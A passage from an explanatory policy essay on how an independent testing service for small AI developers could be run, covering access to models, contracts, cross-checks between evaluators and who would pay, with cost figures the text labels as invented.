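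The alternative is to hand over the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behavior. An evaluator with the weights can run the model on its own computers, keep its questions secret and retrain a copy to see how easily the refusals can be removed. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of the file and later check that the developer released the same version. But anyone who steals the weights has the whole model. That risk may be too great for a company with one product, especially if the testing service stores hundreds of models. Interface access is a sensible default, with weights reserved for tests that need them.

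Employee-level access makes little sense for a company this small. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI amounts to 24 person-months of work, and the small company's ten people supply only 40 in the same period. At an assumed $200,000 per person per year, Apollo's team would cost $400,000. The small company's evaluator needs a list of the training data, both versions of the model, and perhaps an afternoon with the engineer who did the retraining.

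A small developer also can't spend months negotiating. The law firm Neal & Leroy helped METR structure and negotiate its risk assessment pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI (Neal & Leroy, 2026). A service with hundreds of applicants needs one standard contract instead, as NIST has. A standard contract also helps the evaluator, because no applicant can bargain for weaker publication rules.

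The contract could give every developer 30 days to repair a fault and have the model retested. The evaluator would then publish both scores. A wrong score could ruin a company with a single product, so the developer should be able to challenge errors before publication. In return, it should agree not to sue over findings made in good faith. A small developer can't shut an evaluator out of the industry as OpenAI could, but its lawsuit might bankrupt a small evaluator.

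Few small companies could afford several evaluators. The service could instead have a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. If each test cost $50,000, these checks would add an average of $10,000 per applicant.

### Who pays

A service for 100 small developers would cost $6 million a year, at $60,000 per applicant including the checks. The table shows the consequences of each way of raising that money. The costs and revenues are invented.

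| Source of money | Who bears the cost | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Each applicant pays $60,000, or 6% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million | The evaluator wants customers to return |
| Common fund | Developers with combined revenue of $20 billion pay 0.03% of it | The largest contributors may try to steer the fund |
| Public money | Taxpayers pay $6 million | Officials may change priorities or soften findings |
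| Donations | Donors pay whatever they choose | Donors choose which risks to study, and developers still control access |

Fees are the worst way to fund an open testing service. They would keep out many of the companies the service is meant to reach, and an evaluator that charged separately for retests would earn more when models failed. Including one retest in the price would remove that incentive, but the fee would still be a barrier to applying.

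METR can fund itself with donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, nearly twelve times the annual cost in the example. But it plans to spend the money on subjects such as autonomous capabilities and AI incidents, so a chemistry model from a ten-person company would be a low priority.

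A common fund or public money would serve small developers better, provided that whoever runs the service assigns the evaluators. Public money is easier to arrange through an existing agency, but the reported White House requests to CAISI's staff show why an evaluator might not want the government as its only funder. A common fund would need a board without a majority held by the largest contributors, who could otherwise demand lenient tests for themselves and expensive ones for small rivals.

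Large developers have some reason to pay for testing their smaller competitors' models, since a disaster caused by any model could bring regulation for all of them. But each would prefer the others to pay, the same problem that weakened Responsible Care. One solution is a conditional pledge, under which no company owes anything until developers with, say, half of the industry's revenue have signed.
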